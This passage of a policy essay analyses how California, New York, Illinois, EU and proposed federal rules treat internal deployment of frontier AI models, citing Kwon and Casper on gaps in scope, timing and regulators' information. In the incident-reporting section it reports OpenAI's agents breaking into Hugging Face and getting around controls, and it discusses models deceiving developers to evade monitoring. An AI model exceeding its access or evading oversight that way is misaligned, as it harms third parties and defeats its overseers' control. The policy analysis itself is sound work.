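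Illinois followed in 2026. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version printed before final passage, defines "deploy" in nearly the same way and requires the same kind of internal-use summaries. It mainly adds an annual independent audit of each large developer's compliance, beginning in 2028. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out.

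Congress may override all three. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft in June. A Senate draft in September would also displace state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### Europe asks whether the model is on the market

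The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and its original timetable let the European Commission start fining them a year later. These duties depend on "placing on the market," which the Act defines as "the first making available" of a model on the Union market. Read alone, that definition excludes a model that only its developer uses.

The Act's other trigger is "putting into service," which includes supplying an AI system, meaning a complete tool, "for own use" in the Union. The duties that concern frontier developers apply to the models inside these systems, so this trigger does not bring them into force, even though "own use" sounds like internal deployment.

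Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, cite recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act. Under that recital, if a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market." Employees usually work with a model through software that gives it tools and access to files, so Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act covers most internal models doing real work.

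Under the same recital, however, the duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A model that drafts meeting notes would easily fit this exemption, but one that writes most of the code for a commercial successor would not, because the company would struggle to call that work inessential to its product. Many uses fall between these examples. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but are not binding.

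Developers might also rely on the Act's research exemptions. One covers systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Another covers research, testing and development before a model is on the market or in service. Kwon and Casper argue that using AI to speed up work on a commercial model is product development, so the first exemption doesn't cover it. They read the second as ending once a model is deployed, even internally. This reading is sensible, since "for own use" would mean very little if a company could describe all its own use as development.

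Location matters too. An American company whose staff use a model only in California has not put it into service in the Union.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies that sign it detailed ways to comply. Its safety chapter requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle," which includes development before a model goes on the market. The chapter therefore covers an internal model if the company intends to sell it in Europe. But the company must submit its detailed report on the model only when the model goes on the market. Before then, regulators mainly receive the company's framework, which describes its procedures at a high level, and reports of any serious incidents.

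| Law | What counts as deployment or release | Duties for internal use | Added at release | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Giving a third party access | Coverage in the framework; confidential summaries | Public transparency report | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Giving a third party access | As in California, but the state must agree to a different schedule | Public transparency report | In force from January 1, 2027 |
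| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Giving a third party access | As in New York, plus audits of compliance | Public transparency report | Enacted; audits from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Placing a model on the market, possibly including some models in systems for "own use" | Framework, risk assessment and incident reports, if the model is covered | Detailed report to regulators | Duties on models in force since August 2025 |

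### Where internal use can escape the rules

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper found three gaps in how SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU rules and a federal proposal treat internal deployment. The first is unclear scope.

Two state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, refer to a decision to use a model "extensively internally," but neither defines "extensively." The word could refer to the number of employees using the model, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. If a company counts only people, ten researchers who let a model run experiments all night might not be using it extensively. OpenAI's reference to "large-scale" internal deployment has the same weakness, though in that case a company rather than a legislature left the term open. New York's regulator could at least supply a definition, because it can write rules to implement the RAISE Act.

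The gap is smaller than it seems because the word qualifies only one part of the framework. The duty to manage catastrophic risk from internal use has no such qualifier, so it covers use by those ten researchers too.

The revenue threshold leaves a larger gap. Suppose a laboratory raises $5 billion from investors to build the most capable model it can, but sells nothing and never deploys the model. Without large revenue, it would not have to give California a framework or summaries of risk from internal use. Without deployment, it would not have to produce a transparency report either. It would still have to report critical incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect its whistleblowers' rights. The legislature wanted to spare smaller companies that are behind the frontier, but revenue is a poor measure of how close a company is to the frontier if it keeps its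 model to itself.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the federal proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require developers to take part in a government evaluation program and forbid them to deploy a model without complying. But it defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer," so the ban would not apply to a company that kept its model internal. That company would still break the participation rule if it ignored the program.

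### Systems that change between reports

The second gap concerns timing. A company that sells a model has reason to keep each version stable because customers build products on it. An internal model can change every day as staff retrain it, connect it to other systems or make copies for different jobs. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February. No single change looks important, but by March the system may be able to do much more than it could when the company assessed it.

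The state laws partly address this by requiring regular summaries, which Kwon and Casper describe as quarterly. In California, quarterly is just the default. Only New York and the engrossed text of the Illinois bill require the state to agree to a different schedule.

Even with quarterly reports, a company can use a model widely inside the company for weeks before it has to tell the state. Suppose Anthropic's summaries were due on February 15 and May 15. Wide internal use of Mythos Preview began on February 24, 2026, and Anthropic announced the model on April 7. Those six weeks would fall between two reports, so the state could have learned about the model from the news first.

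The state laws' requirements are partly ongoing, because a company must comply with its framework every day. If the framework requires a new review whenever a model gets dangerous permissions, the law enforces that requirement. If the framework doesn't require one, the company can let a model that summarized documents in January launch training runs in February without taking on any new duty at that point.

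The European Code is better here, because it links new assessments to changes in the model and its use. A company may have to update its report if the model gets access to additional tools or uses much more computing power while running. However, the company decides whether a change has "materially undermined" its earlier safety case, so it can judge 20 small changes one at a time and find that none matters. The duty to update a report also doesn't help much if the company hasn't yet had to write one for that model.

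### What regulators can find out

The third gap is that regulators lack information about internal models. Users, journalists, researchers and rivals examine a released model, and a regulator can buy access to it. With an internal model, the regulator depends almost entirely on the developer for what it knows.

SB 53 relies on two kinds of report, and Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page directs companies to a secure portal for both. The periodic reports are summaries, and the law doesn't entitle Cal OES to the test results behind them. An honest summary could still leave out details that an expert would have noticed, and those details can matter. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, the reviewers thought less of the company's monitoring after seeing examples that were left out of the public version.

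Under state law, a company must report stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to loss of control over a model. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a company's best unreleased model and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to report the theft under this category.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the most serious known incident of its kind, but on the public facts, SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report it. Nobody is known to have been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The only remaining category of reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The agents did get around controls, but it isn't obvious that they did so by deceiving OpenAI.

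Employees can fill some of the gap. California protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. Kwon and Casper think insiders may be the only reliable source of information when a company breaks the rules, though someone has to recognize the problem and risk their career to report it.

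The federal proposal would let officials ask for a company's code, training data and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. New York's registration will avoid this problem by giving its regulator a list of developers, although not of their internal models.

The annual audits in Illinois go furthest, and Kwon and Casper wrote too early to consider them. Under the engrossed text, the auditor gets all reasonably necessary materials and assesses the company's internal controls. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings. These audits should expose a company that claims to monitor all its internal agents but monitors only half. They are less likely to expose a weak framework that the company follows perfectly, because the auditor checks compliance.

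### What fuller disclosure would involve

Kwon and Casper suggest building on California's confidential reports. Companies would send the underlying test data and explain their methods, and the state would set criteria for an adequate assessment. The state would have to look more closely at models with certain abilities or levels of risk.

They also consider basing duties on how a system is used, so that an internal model would come under the rules when the company relied on it for important work, gave it access to sensitive infrastructure or ran it with reduced safeguards. The list of privileged tasks in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* could help make these triggers concrete. For example, a company that reported that its newest model was generating training data would give the state a much better idea of the danger than one that reported "extensive"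 use.

A weakness of this approach is that regulators can't easily check how a company uses its model. A limit on the total computing power a company can use to run a model before complying would be easier to verify and harder to evade. But a million harmless summaries would count more toward that limit than one dangerous change to a monitoring system.

Companies may object to the burden. While SB 53 was before the legislature, the technology trade group TechNet opposed it unless it was amended, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A rule requiring a new report after every change to an internal model would be very expensive and would make important changes hard to find among trivial ones. A rule limited to new privileged tasks would be much cheaper, and a careful developer should already be recording when it gives a model such access.

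Security is a more serious objection, because an office that held detailed accounts of every developer's monitors and unreleased models would be an obvious target for spies. California reduces this risk, but doesn't remove it, by limiting access to officials with a specific need to know. Under the engrossed Illinois text, a company may require auditors to read sensitive documents on its premises and may forbid them to copy or remove anything. State inspectors could work the same way, which would keep the most dangerous details inside the company.

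Kwon and Casper accept developers' concern about trade secrets, but point out that regulators in banking, nuclear power and medicine already handle secrets of similar value. The state laws partly address the concern by exempting reports on internal use from public records requests.

Because of that protection, the public learns nothing from the reports. Even lawmakers may receive incident reports with the trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymous, combined information about incidents, but it has no such duty for the internal-use summaries. Publishing a yearly count of the developers that let unreleased models work on their successors would not reveal any company's methods.

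### How much of the line comes from product law

Kwon and Casper trace the gaps to assumptions that lawmakers inherited from product regulation: that a company finishes developing a product before anyone uses it, that the danger comes from outsiders using it, and that duties should begin when it enters the market. These assumptions work well for products like toasters, which can do little harm before they are sold.

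The European Act shows the inherited focus on the market most clearly. The EU adopted it largely under its power to regulate the internal market, so "placing on the market" was a natural starting point. The revenue threshold in the American laws has a similar effect, because it depends on a developer's sales.

An inherited rule isn't necessarily wrong, and parts of the distinction rest on relevant differences. Customers need to know a model's intended uses and whom to contact about problems, while a company's own staff can ask a colleague. Publishing details of an unreleased model could help its developer's rivals or a thief. The California Legislature similarly justifies keeping the internal reports confidential on the grounds that disclosing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

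Release is also easy to observe because anyone can check when a product went on sale, whereas internal use may spread from one researcher to a whole company without a clear beginning. This is a practical reason to use release as a trigger, but it doesn't make internal use any safer. Lawmakers could choose another event that leaves a record, such as the first time a company lets a model change its training code.

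None of these differences justifies giving the state less evidence about an internal model than it needs to judge the risk. Confidentiality is a reason to restrict who reads a report, but not to shorten it. Regulators in other fields don't wait for a sale. Kwon and Casper mention that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies must submit their trial plans before testing a drug on people.

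The U.S. Senate draft that Stan describes would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. If the government can block only releases, a company whose model is blocked could still use it internally to build the next one.
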